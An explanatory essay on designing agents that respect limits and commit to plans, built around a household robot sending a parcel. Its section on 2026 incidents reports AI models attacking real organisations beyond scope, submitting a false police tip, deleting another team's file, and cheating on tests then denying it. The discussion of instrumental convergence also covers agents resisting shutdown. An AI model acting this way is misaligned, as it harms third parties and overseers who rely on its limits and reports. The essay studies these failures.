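No valid plan can now use this action on the neighbour's booking. The extra computation is negligible, but someone has to think of every unacceptable action in advance. If the courier's website also lets customers change a pickup address, and the description includes an unrestricted action for that, the robot can still redirect the neighbour's slot without cancelling anything. A hierarchical planner avoids this problem because it can only use its recipes, but it also misses harmless plans that the recipes don't cover.

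Researchers who study rules in groups of agents call a rule "regimented" when the system makes it impossible to break. Designers can instead store the rule in the agent as a norm, which the agent can weigh against other considerations. The BOID architecture, which Broersen, Dastani and colleagues proposed in 2001, adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of a BDI agent and settles conflicts with a priority order. If obligations outrank desires, the robot leaves the neighbour's slot alone despite its desire to save 8 euros.

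Norms are more useful than regimentation when a rule has exceptions. Suppose the rule is never to spend Ana's money without asking. At 14:58 she isn't answering, and the parcel contains medicine that somebody needs tonight. A robot that cannot break the rule misses the deadline for booking the courier. One that treats the rule as a norm can book in time, but only if its designers foresaw the exception and ranked urgent medicine above the rule.

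A prohibition can also sit outside the agent, in a "shield" that checks each action just before it takes effect and blocks or replaces those that break a safety rule. This works even when nobody understands how the agent chooses its actions. With outdated information, though, a shield might let the robot cancel a booking that was Ana's a minute ago. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended shields to cope with delayed observations and tested them on simulated cars, where the rule was to avoid collisions. That rule is much easier to specify than one against actions Ana would mind.

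Language-model agents usually receive prohibitions as sentences in their instructions, and nothing forces them to comply. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the prompt. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and for four models an instruction against cheating made it more common. Some of the remaining cheating shifted to other methods. These rates probably don't carry over to household errands, because the exercises involve getting at protected data. But the results show that a written prohibition can help a lot without being reliable.

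### Putting a price on side effects

Instead of listing forbidden actions, designers can make the agent pay for what it changes. A simple version gives each plan π the total cost

C(π) = c(π) + λ · d(s_π, s_b),

where c(π) is the plan's ordinary cost, s_π is the state it leads to, and s_b is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The function d counts the differences between the two states that Ana's request did not call for, and λ is the price of each difference. With λ = 10, the two options cost:

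- Ana's own booking: 8 + 10 × 0 = 8
- The cancelled booking: 0 + 10 × 1 = 10

The robot now books its own slot, although nobody wrote a rule about neighbours. The penalty covers any side effect the description can express, including ones its designers never considered.

However, it works here only because 10 is more than 8. If a late booking costs 12 euros, cancelling the neighbour's slot is cheaper again. A higher λ fixes this but can make the robot useless. Suppose d also counts the tape used in packing. At λ = 25, Ana's own booking then costs 8 + 25 = 33 euros, more than the 30 euros that delivery was worth to her in the printer example, so the robot does nothing.

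The measure d raises harder questions. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an agent for making states harder to reach. On this measure, cancelling the neighbour's slot at 14:30 may cost very little, because somebody could still restore the booking before 15:00. Unfortunately, the neighbour doesn't know that he needs to. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty is

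Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still do on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. If none of these goals depends on the neighbour's parcel, the penalty for cancelling his slot can be zero.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the robot compares the kitchen with how it looked in the morning, changes that Ana makes count against it, so it has a reason to stop her unpacking the shopping. Comparing with what would have happened without the robot avoids this, but can produce other odd behaviour. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the outcome of each action with the outcome of doing nothing at that step.

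### Asking when unsure

An agent that is uncertain about the goal can have a reason to ask. Suppose the neighbour may no longer need his slot and may have offered it to Ana, but the robot doesn't know. If he hasn't offered it, cancelling it causes trouble that Ana would pay 50 euros to avoid. Interrupting her costs the equivalent of 1 euro. Let q be the probability that Ana would not accept the cancellation. Cancelling without asking has an expected cost of 50q euros, and booking a new slot costs 8 euros. Asking first has an expected cost of 1 + 8q euros, because the robot has to book a new slot only if Ana says no.

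| q | Cancel without asking | Book a new slot | Ask Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 8.00 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 8.00 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 45.00 | 8.00 | 8.20 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when q is between about 2.4% and 87.5%. The robot has no rule requiring it to ask, and it doesn't have to wait for Ana's approval before every action. Assistance games, in which the machine doesn't initially know the reward it shares with a person, build on the same idea.

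This fails in the top row, where a robot that is wrongly 99% sure that the cancellation is fine goes ahead without asking. A robot that is unsure only about Ana's wishes will also cancel the neighbour's booking if she says that she doesn't care about him. Protecting him requires a norm or a penalty in addition to the robot's uncertainty.

### Do different ends recommend the same means?

The neighbour's slot is useful for one particular errand, but some researchers argue that other means are useful for almost any end, so designers should expect agents to pursue them whatever their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and preserve their goals unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies. For example, a chess-playing robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot play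 chess once it is off.

Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping final goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

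The argument assumes that an agent has goals about the future, reasons well about how to reach them, and can get these things without giving up too much. It shows that such an agent has a reason to get them, but other reasons may outweigh that one. Ana's robot could do more errands with more money, but if it spends the afternoon raising money, it will miss the 17:00 deadline.

Gallow's reply, *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), uses decision theory to test the claim about a "wide range" of goals. He supposes that an agent's basic desires are random, so that no outcome has an advantage at the start, and asks which choices a rational agent would then be more likely to make. In a single choice between two certain outcomes, neither is more likely than the other, even if the agent ends up richer in one of them. Gallow does find three biases:

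- The agent tends to leave less to chance. A gamble averages over several outcomes, so among three or more options it is less likely to be the very best.
- It tends to preserve its desires, because a future self with different desires would make choices that serve the present ones less well.
- It tends to prefer options that leave it more choices later. If one option leads to a single outcome and another keeps three open, and all four are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the favourite lies behind the second option with probability 3/4.

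He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's later claim, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine.

A defender of Bostrom can recover part of the list from Gallow's third bias by counting resources and continued operation as having more choices. Money is useful mainly because of what its owner can do with it later, and a switched-off agent has no choices. Turner and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021): in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions.

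Random desires are also a questionable model of real agents, whose developers train them on particular tasks. Such training could make the biases weaker or stronger. Gallow's result therefore undermines a quick inference from "almost any goal" to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is safe. The goal of Ana's robot is known, so nobody needs to average over random ones. If delivering the parcel is all that counts, being switched off at 14:50 hinders that goal and taking the neighbour's slot helps it.

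### What agents did in 2026

Recent incidents may help explain where such failures come from in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had been given a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

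Claude Mythos 5's stated belief was false, but the model also lacked a firm limit on risking harm to others. In July, Anthropic had described the behavior as a failure of belief. It changed its view after rerunning the models from points in the middle of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

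Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The failure came from this mistaken belief and from a missing limit, since none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. A third model, for internal research, tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In most reruns, though, it carried on attacking. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

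Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of these cases, so they offer little support for the idea that the models had a general drive to gain resources or survive. Mythos 5 did try to obtain money, but because a step in its task required it. This is a small-scale example of the kind of means-ends reasoning Omohundro described. Some of the models also tried to stop the task, which would be surprising if they had a general drive to keep operating. The incidents involved only seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

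This kind of failure can also happen without a misconfigured connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The natural explanation is that a limit on means was missing or ineffective, though the counts alone cannot rule out false beliefs about what was in scope.

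The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were much less serious. Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. When a model worked around a restriction that blocked one route, its failure was in not treating the restriction as a reason to leave the data alone.

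Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, and on 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia through a police tip line's form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". As in the example of the changed pickup address, the list of prohibitions missed a case. The goal was also partly at fault, because performing a made-up task on a real page can have real effects.

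Cheating on tests is a related failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

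Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences are still too large for all current agents to be cheating about equally often.

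Gray Swan's rates combine different kinds of failure. An agent that tampers with the scorer, or meets a request in a way that defeats its purpose, is pursuing the wrong goal. One that crosses a boundary on the way to the right goal lacks a limit on means. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. It did free up space, but it harmed someone whose interests the task didn't mention, just as the robot would with the neighbour's slot.

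User complaints suggest that such overreach is more common than cheating in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to notice and report a deleted folder than a cheat, so the true proportions may be quite different.

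## Committing to a plan

With the neighbour's slot ruled out, Ana and her robot still have two acceptable means, the walk and a paid courier. Suppose Ana settles on the walk at 14:30. Nothing visible happens until she starts packing at 15:30, but from 14:30 on she keeps the late afternoon free, and she lets the courier's booking deadline pass at 15:00 without worrying about it. She does this because she has adopted a plan. Her beliefs and desires don't explain the change, since she still wants to avoid the walk, and a belief that she will walk could be a mere prediction, like a belief that it will rain.

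### Why a plan needs a state of its own

Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), give an engineering argument for storing intentions separately, using air traffic control as their example. The wind may change while aircraft are following a landing order. Under decision theory, the system should choose again after every change, but deliberation is too slow for that. An ordinary computer program runs without reassessing anything, so it may continue with a plan that no longer works. An agent that takes a middle course must store its latest choice, because otherwise it has nothing to keep or reconsider.

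The philosopher Michael Bratman reached a similar conclusion about people in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In the version that Bratman and colleagues wrote for machines, an adopted plan does three jobs in later reasoning:

- It sets problems. Having decided to take the parcel to the depot, Ana has to work out when to pack and where the tape is.
- It excludes options. She need not consider a video call at 16:00, because she will be out walking.
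- It supplies assumptions. She will be at the depot at about 16:10, so she can plan to buy bread next door.

A plan can do these jobs only if it is consistent, both internally and with the agent's beliefs. The agent must be able to carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true. Ana's plans fail this test if she intends to leave at 15:55 and also to take the 16:00 call at her desk. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way, which is one reason to store them separately from plans.

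Plans must also be means-end coherent, that is, the agent has to fill in the missing steps in time. At 14:30 Ana may leave open who will print the label, but somebody must take on that job by 16:40 or she will leave too late. She would have had to choose much earlier if she had settled on sending the parcel by courier.

The third demand is stability. If Ana reconsidered the choice between walking and the courier every five minutes from 14:00 to 15:00, she would deliberate a dozen times and could never rely on being near the bakery. Bratman and colleagues require only that plans be relatively resistant to reconsideration, and their design lets important news override that resistance.

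Finally, plans should be partial. Ana knows little at 14:30 about which pavement will be crowded at 16:00, so a detailed route would probably need changing. She can leave open both the route and what she does between 14:30 and 15:30. Partial plans are also easier to keep consistent. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book without specifying how to pay, because one could use a credit card.

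Of the designs compared so far, only the BDI architecture has a dedicated component for committing to a plan. A classical planner only outputs a plan, which another program has to keep and carry out. An MDP policy contains no adopted plan, and a language-model agent's only record of its plan is usually the text it wrote earlier.

### Choice with commitment

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expresses Bratman's ideas in formal logic. It defines intention in terms of belief and choice, rather than treating it as a basic state, by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) explains these definitions clearly.

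The starting point is a set of possible courses of events. BEL(p) means that p is true in every course the agent considers possible. CHOOSE(p) means that p is true in every course the agent has chosen, and the chosen courses must be among those it considers possible. An achievement goal is then something the agent has chosen to be true later and believes to be false now:

A-GOAL(p) = CHOOSE(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p)

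A persistent goal adds the commitment:

P-GOAL(p) = A-GOAL(p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬CHOOSE(LATER p))

The symbol □ means "always", so □¬p means that p will never be true. The added clause requires the agent to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true before it stops choosing p. If p is "the parcel is at the depot by 17:00", the robot may drop the goal once it believes that it has delivered the parcel. It may also drop the goal at 16:50 if the parcel is still unpacked and it believes that the parcel can't arrive in time, but not just because it would rather vacuum.

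An intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(a) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

Here the question mark turns a statement into a test, and the semicolon means "followed immediately by". The agent is committed to having done a just after believing that it was about to do a. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If the robot bumps into the printer and a label comes out, Ana has her label, but the robot has not carried out its intention to print one.

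Cohen and Levesque also allow a commitment to depend on a further belief or goal. The robot can intend to deliver the parcel on condition that Ana still wants it delivered, and can drop the intention when it learns that she doesn't.

### The Little Nell problem

An intention normally comes with a belief that it will succeed, which allows Ana to plan on being near the bakery. In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott showed how this belief can lead an agent to abandon the intention. In his example, a villain has tied Little Nell to a railway track, and a train is coming. Dudley has time to save her and decides to do so. Because he is confident in his plans, he now believes that Nell will be saved. He sees no point in planning something that will happen anyway, so he drops his plan and the train kills her. In the same way, the robot could conclude from its own plan that the parcel will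 reach the depot, abandon the delivery, and go back to charging.

Dudley's mistake is hard to state exactly because the rule he misapplied is a good one. *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason, 2016) gives the example of Alex, who intends to buy beer for the weekend and then hears that a friend is bringing some. Alex should drop his plan. A good rule has to allow this while still requiring Dudley to keep his intention.

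McDermott saw that Dudley should reason that Nell will die unless he saves her, but he did not formalise this because "unless is a nontrivial concept". Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* die, which remains true after he has made his plan. Thomason objects that this gives agents far too many reasons. A share price might rise or fall, for example, so an investor would have reason to plan both to buy and to sell. Haas's proposal also fails to release Alex, since the friend might forget the beer.

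On Cohen and Levesque's definition, a persistent goal ends when the agent believes that it has already been achieved or never will be. Dudley believes only that Nell *will* be safe, so he keeps his goal and saves her. But the same rule has Alex go out and buy beer he doesn't need. Thomason considers such agents too resolute, though he allows that this may suit robots that take their goals from commands. Conditional commitments partly meet the objection, because Alex could intend to buy beer only as long as nobody else is bringing any, but he would have to think of that condition in advance.

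Thomason's own rule is to abandon an intention if you believe that its goal would be achieved even if you acted on no plan to achieve it. Suppose the robot plans to walk, but would book the courier if it didn't. The parcel would arrive either way, but under this rule the robot keeps its plan to walk, because the parcel would not arrive if the robot dropped all its plans for delivering it. Applying the rule need not take much computation. If the robot stores the reasons for its beliefs about the future, it can check whether its belief that the parcel will be at the depot depends on its own intended actions, and keep the intention if it does.

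In one unsettled case, Dudley and a colleague each promise to rescue Nell if the other doesn't. Each takes the other's promise as a guarantee, so both stay at home. If each also works out that the other will reason this way, both go. Each further step of reasoning reverses the answer again, and Thomason's rule does not settle where to stop. Ana and the robot could similarly leave a parcel on the table if they made such promises and then couldn't talk to each other.

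### Intended and merely foreseen effects

A patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she intends only the filling. If she also intended the pain, she would have to look for ways to cause it, and taking a painkiller would conflict with her intentions. Because she only foresees the pain, she can plan to take one. Likewise, a robot that expects a walk to drain its battery should be free to plan a recharge.

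This is awkward for a logic of possible courses of events. If the patient believes that fillings always hurt, every course she considers possible that contains a filling also contains pain. Her chosen courses are among these, so she has chosen the pain too. Cohen and Levesque reply that she isn't committed to the pain, because she would stop choosing it if she came to believe that the filling wouldn't hurt. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) object that this reply works only if her belief changes at some point. A patient who remains certain of the pain throughout would still count as intending it.

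In their own logic, belief, goal and intention are three separate basic states, each with its own set of possible worlds. Every world that the patient believes possible must have a matching goal world, but there can be extra goal worlds that match none of her beliefs, including one where the filling is painless. She has a goal only if it holds in all her goal worlds, so pain is not among her goals, even if she is certain of it. This gives the right answer, although the logic doesn't explain where the painless world comes from. It also doesn't solve the related problem that the agent intends every logical truth, such as that the parcel will either be at the depot or not.

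A philosophical puzzle underlies the formal one. *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (Rozeboom, 2015) describes a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. If he decides to attend the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts, he hasn't fully settled what to do. A proper decision therefore seems to include the known drawbacks. But if people intend whatever they decide, the father intends to leave his child at school, and the patient intends her pain.

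Bratman answers that people choose a whole scenario, and that their personal policies can keep some of its side effects out of their intentions. Rozeboom replies that people without a relevant policy can also foresee a harm without intending it. On his account, considering an option already involves a conditional intention of the form "do this for the sake of that end, if I decide to". When the person decides, the intention keeps its original end, while the decision also includes accepting the option's downsides.

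A designer could use this distinction by having Ana's robot record her decision along with the drawbacks she had accepted. The robot could then tell an old objection from a new one. Ana knew at 14:30 that the walk would be tiring, so her tiredness at 15:55 gives the robot no reason to reopen the question, but a newly closed bridge might.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Because Rao and Georgeff treat intention as basic, they can state separately how long an agent should keep an intention, and they describe three strategies. In the table, E◇φ means that φ comes true in at least one future that is still possible, and GOAL(E◇φ) means that the agent has this as a goal. Suppose the robot intends to deliver the parcel and then learns one of two pieces of news.

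| Strategy | Keeps the intention until | The depot has closed early | Ana no longer wants it sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | Sets out anyway | Sets out anyway |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇φ) | Stops | Sets out anyway |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(E◇φ) | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded robot stops when the depot is shut because, in this logic, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable.

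Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so every such agent eventually believes it has succeeded. The proof guarantees that this belief is true only if the agent's beliefs are always correct. With the depot shut, the robot could satisfy these axioms only by wrongly believing that it had delivered the parcel. An agent that reports success on an impossible task may therefore be blindly committed, though the report could have other causes.

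Rao and Georgeff also suggest a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. This seems right for a household robot, which would drop the errand when Ana did but would not reconsider whether to walk or use the courier while the walk was still possible.

### Objections to the logics

In 1992 Munindar Singh pointed out that Cohen and Levesque's agents cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true. After the robot puts a strip of tape on the box, it believes that "I have just put on a strip of tape" is true, so it cannot intend to make that true. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected result. The robot intends the first strip to close the top and the next one to close the bottom.

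Singh also objected that an agent could hold two intentions at once only if it knew in advance how to interleave all their steps. This requirement conflicts with Bratman's view that plans are usually partial. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment without a complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent also believes it is about to carry out a plan that will work. Ana can weakly intend both to send the parcel and to cook dinner without knowing at 14:30 when she will chop the onions.

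His remaining objection concerns a theorem under which a persistent goal will come true even if the agent does nothing to achieve it. The theorem holds under certain conditions, including that the agent never comes to believe the goal impossible. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't procrastinate forever, so a lasting commitment eventually leads to a strong intention and a plan.

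These repairs make the theory more plausible but no easier to run. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that many system builders see little practical use in logics that have no complete set of axioms and that computers cannot evaluate efficiently. They respond by building simplified programs that give up some of the logic's expressive power. The formulas remain useful as specifications. A tester can use them to check whether a robot drops an errand when Ana cancels it, even if the robot itself never proves a theorem.

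### Signs of commitment in people

*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used simple navigation games to test whether people with two equally good options stick with the one they picked first, which beliefs and desires alone would not explain. Participants moved a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions did not mention commitment. For comparison, an MDP model with some random noise played the same games, guided only by the value of reaching a restaurant and the number of steps needed to get there.

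In the first experiment, with 50 students, random drifts sometimes pushed the character off course. In the last round, the game deliberately pushed the character closer to the other restaurant as soon as the participant's moves revealed a destination. The second experiment added barriers and crossroads where one path led to only one restaurant and an equally short path kept both within reach. The third experiment repeated the crossroads online with 61 people. In the fourth, each time the participant reached one destination, a new one appeared and the other stayed where it was.

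| Situation | People | Desire-driven model |
|---|---|---|
| Drift leaves the other restaurant closer | 70% kept their original destination | 0% |
| Drift leaves both equally far away | 95% kept it | 55% |
| Crossroads after four steps | 86% took the path to one restaurant only (64% online) | No preference |
| Crossroads at the start (online) | 34% took that path | No preference |
| Old and new destinations equally far away | Favoured the old one, by odds of about 1.34 to 1 | No preference |

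Cheng and colleagues call these signs goal perseverance, self-binding and temporal leap, the last being commitment to a later goal before reaching the current one. The crossroads results are the most surprising, because people gave up an option when they didn't need to. They did this only after a few steps, and the online participants at first preferred to keep both restaurants within reach. When Cheng and colleagues moved the restaurants so that either path led to both, people no longer favored the path that had previously ruled one out, so the layout of the barriers doesn't explain that preference.

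The results rule out this model more clearly than they rule out desire-based explanations in general. The model left out the time and effort of thinking. If replanning took effort, sticking with a slightly worse restaurant could be the best choice overall. Cheng and colleagues accept that this could explain much of the perseverance, though they note that it fits poorly with such easy maps and with people keeping their options open at the start. They also suggest that commitment makes people easier to predict. A program that inferred destinations from movements identified people's destinations sooner than the model's. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly add in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that stable goals can protect people from distraction and keep them motivated when rewards are far off.

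An agent with no commitments can look committed in a test because the option it has been approaching is usually still the best one. In the first nine rounds of the first experiment, where the drifts were random, people reached their original destination 96% of the time and the model 92%. A test can tell committed and uncommitted agents apart only when circumstances change just enough to make another option as good or better.

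### Do learned systems have intentions?

Developers don't program a store of intentions into a language model, so evidence that it has intentions must come from its behaviour or internal activity. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a behavioural test based on reasons for acting. Under this test, an agent that did a intended to cause an outcome o if another action a′ would have been just as good for the agent had a′ also been guaranteed to cause o.

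In the courier example, delivery is worth 30 euros. Cancelling the neighbour's booking gets the robot a slot at no cost, so the result is worth the full 30 euros, while booking its own slot costs 8 euros and leaves 22.

- If booking were also guaranteed to produce a free slot, it would be worth 30, as much as cancelling. The robot therefore intended to get a free slot.
- If booking were also guaranteed to strand the neighbour's parcel, it would still be worth 22. The robot therefore did not intend to strand the parcel, although it foresaw this.

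Under the same test, an agent also intends the necessary steps towards its goal. A robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends to stay on, since it would have no reason to resist if it were guaranteed to stay on.

Ward and colleagues refine the definition for cases where one reason isn't enough. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would have persuaded her. The refined test uses a set of outcomes that together make the alternative just as good, where every outcome in the set is needed. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, isn't in the set because it makes no difference. A further refinement restricts the test to particular circumstances, so that an agent doesn't count as intending what happened by luck.

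The definition refers to the agent's own beliefs and values, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore also define a purely behavioural version, and apply it to language models and to agents trained with reinforcement learning. A tester could rerun the household model with a message saying that Ana has been given a free slot, and check whether it now leaves the neighbour's booking alone. The behavioural version matches the original only if the agent chooses optimally in each altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

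Real models may not meet these conditions. A model may disbelieve the message, just as Claude Mythos 5 discounted evidence that its surroundings were real in the 2026 incidents. An agent that has already settled on a plan may also carry on out of commitment after its reason has disappeared, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the reason had never mattered. The tester can avoid this by changing the situation before the agent makes up its mind. Cano Córdoba proposes a graded alternative, an "intention quotient" for assessing responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

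Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. A model could cancel the booking to get a free slot without any plan for what comes next. Evidence that a model has a plan has to show that something inside the model fixes a later target before the model reaches it.

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has found some evidence that language models plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted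 "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word. These results show that the target shaped the words before it. Dong and colleagues found wider but weaker evidence in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They could predict features of the whole answer, such as its length, from a model's internal state before it began to answer, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

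The rhyme resembles means-ends reasoning, since the model has an end in view and finds words that lead to it. It is much weaker evidence of commitment, because the model represented two endings at once and the plan had to last for only one line. Ana's robot has to keep its plan from 14:30 until 16:10, through messages, tool calls and a possible printer jam. A test modelled on the drift experiment would let the robot choose the walk, then make the courier slightly better before 15:00, and repeat this with increasingly large changes. A robot with no commitment would switch at the smallest improvement, and a blindly committed one would never switch. The robot would also fail if it both booked the courier and set off with the parcel, or if it were still describing the merits of each option when 15:00 passed.

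## Carrying out the plan and deciding when to reconsider it

At 14:30 Ana settled on the walk. Suppose she leaves the errand to the robot, which has adopted a plan to pack at 15:30, print at 15:50 and leave at 15:55. Before the parcel reaches the depot, things will happen that the plan doesn't mention. A closed bridge should make the robot reconsider the plan, but most other news should not. The robot needs a routine for carrying out the plan while watching for news, and a way to decide which news matters.

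### The control loop

A BDI agent repeats one short cycle for as long as it runs. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, describe it as a handful of functions that revise beliefs, generate options, filter them and select an action. Here is one pass through the cycle at 14:40, when the courier company announces that its price has fallen from 8 euros to 7:

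1. Perceive: the robot reads the message.
2. Update beliefs: it replaces the old price with the new one.
3. Generate options: the plan doesn't yet include finding the tape, so means-ends reasoning suggests the hall cupboard and the desk. The new price also suggests booking the courier, which no part of the plan called for.
4. Filter: booking the courier conflicts with the intention to walk, so the robot drops that option. Both places to look for tape fit the plan.
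5. Deliberate: the robot compares the two places and settles on the cupboard.
6. Act: it carries out the next step of its plan, which is now to go to the cupboard.
7. Check: it looks at whether the step worked, and whether the errand is finished, impossible or no longer wanted. Then the cycle starts again.

Simari and Parsons treat steps 4 and 5 as a single function. Separating them makes it clearer where computation is saved, because a filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation.

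The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed at SRI International in the 1980s, runs a cycle of this type. Engineers write recipes in advance and attach conditions to each one. PRS then generates options mostly by looking up the recipes that match its current goals and beliefs, so it doesn't usually have to search for a plan from scratch. Its applications included fault diagnosis for the space shuttle.

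In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (a panel discussion by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Georgeff explains why a belief-desire-intention system has to store its goals as well as its tasks. A conventional program keeps no record of why it is running a subroutine, so if the subroutine fails, the program cannot look for another way to reach the same goal unless a programmer anticipated that failure. Martha Pollack adds that PRS does not require its users to include a filter on new options. A designer can build a PRS application that weighs every new option in full, so a program can have a store labelled "intentions" without being committed to anything.

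### One rule and two failures

In 1996 Anand Rao condensed the ideas behind PRS into a small programming language, AgentSpeak. A rule in AgentSpeak has a trigger, a context that must be true, and a body of steps:

```
+!at_depot(P) : at_home(P) & minutes_left(M) & M >= 40
   <- !packed(P);
      !labelled(P);
      carry(P).
```

The trigger, `+!at_depot(P)`, occurs when the agent acquires the goal of having parcel P at the depot. The rule applies if the parcel is at home and at least 40 minutes remain before closing time. In the body, an exclamation mark introduces a subgoal, for which the agent has to find another rule. `carry(P)` is an action the robot can perform directly.

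Suppose something delays the robot and the goal arrives only at 16:00. With 60 minutes left, the rule applies, and the robot adopts the rule's body as an intention. It finishes packing at 16:20. It then applies a second rule, to reach the subgoal `!labelled(P)` by printing, but at 16:25 the printer jams and the action fails.

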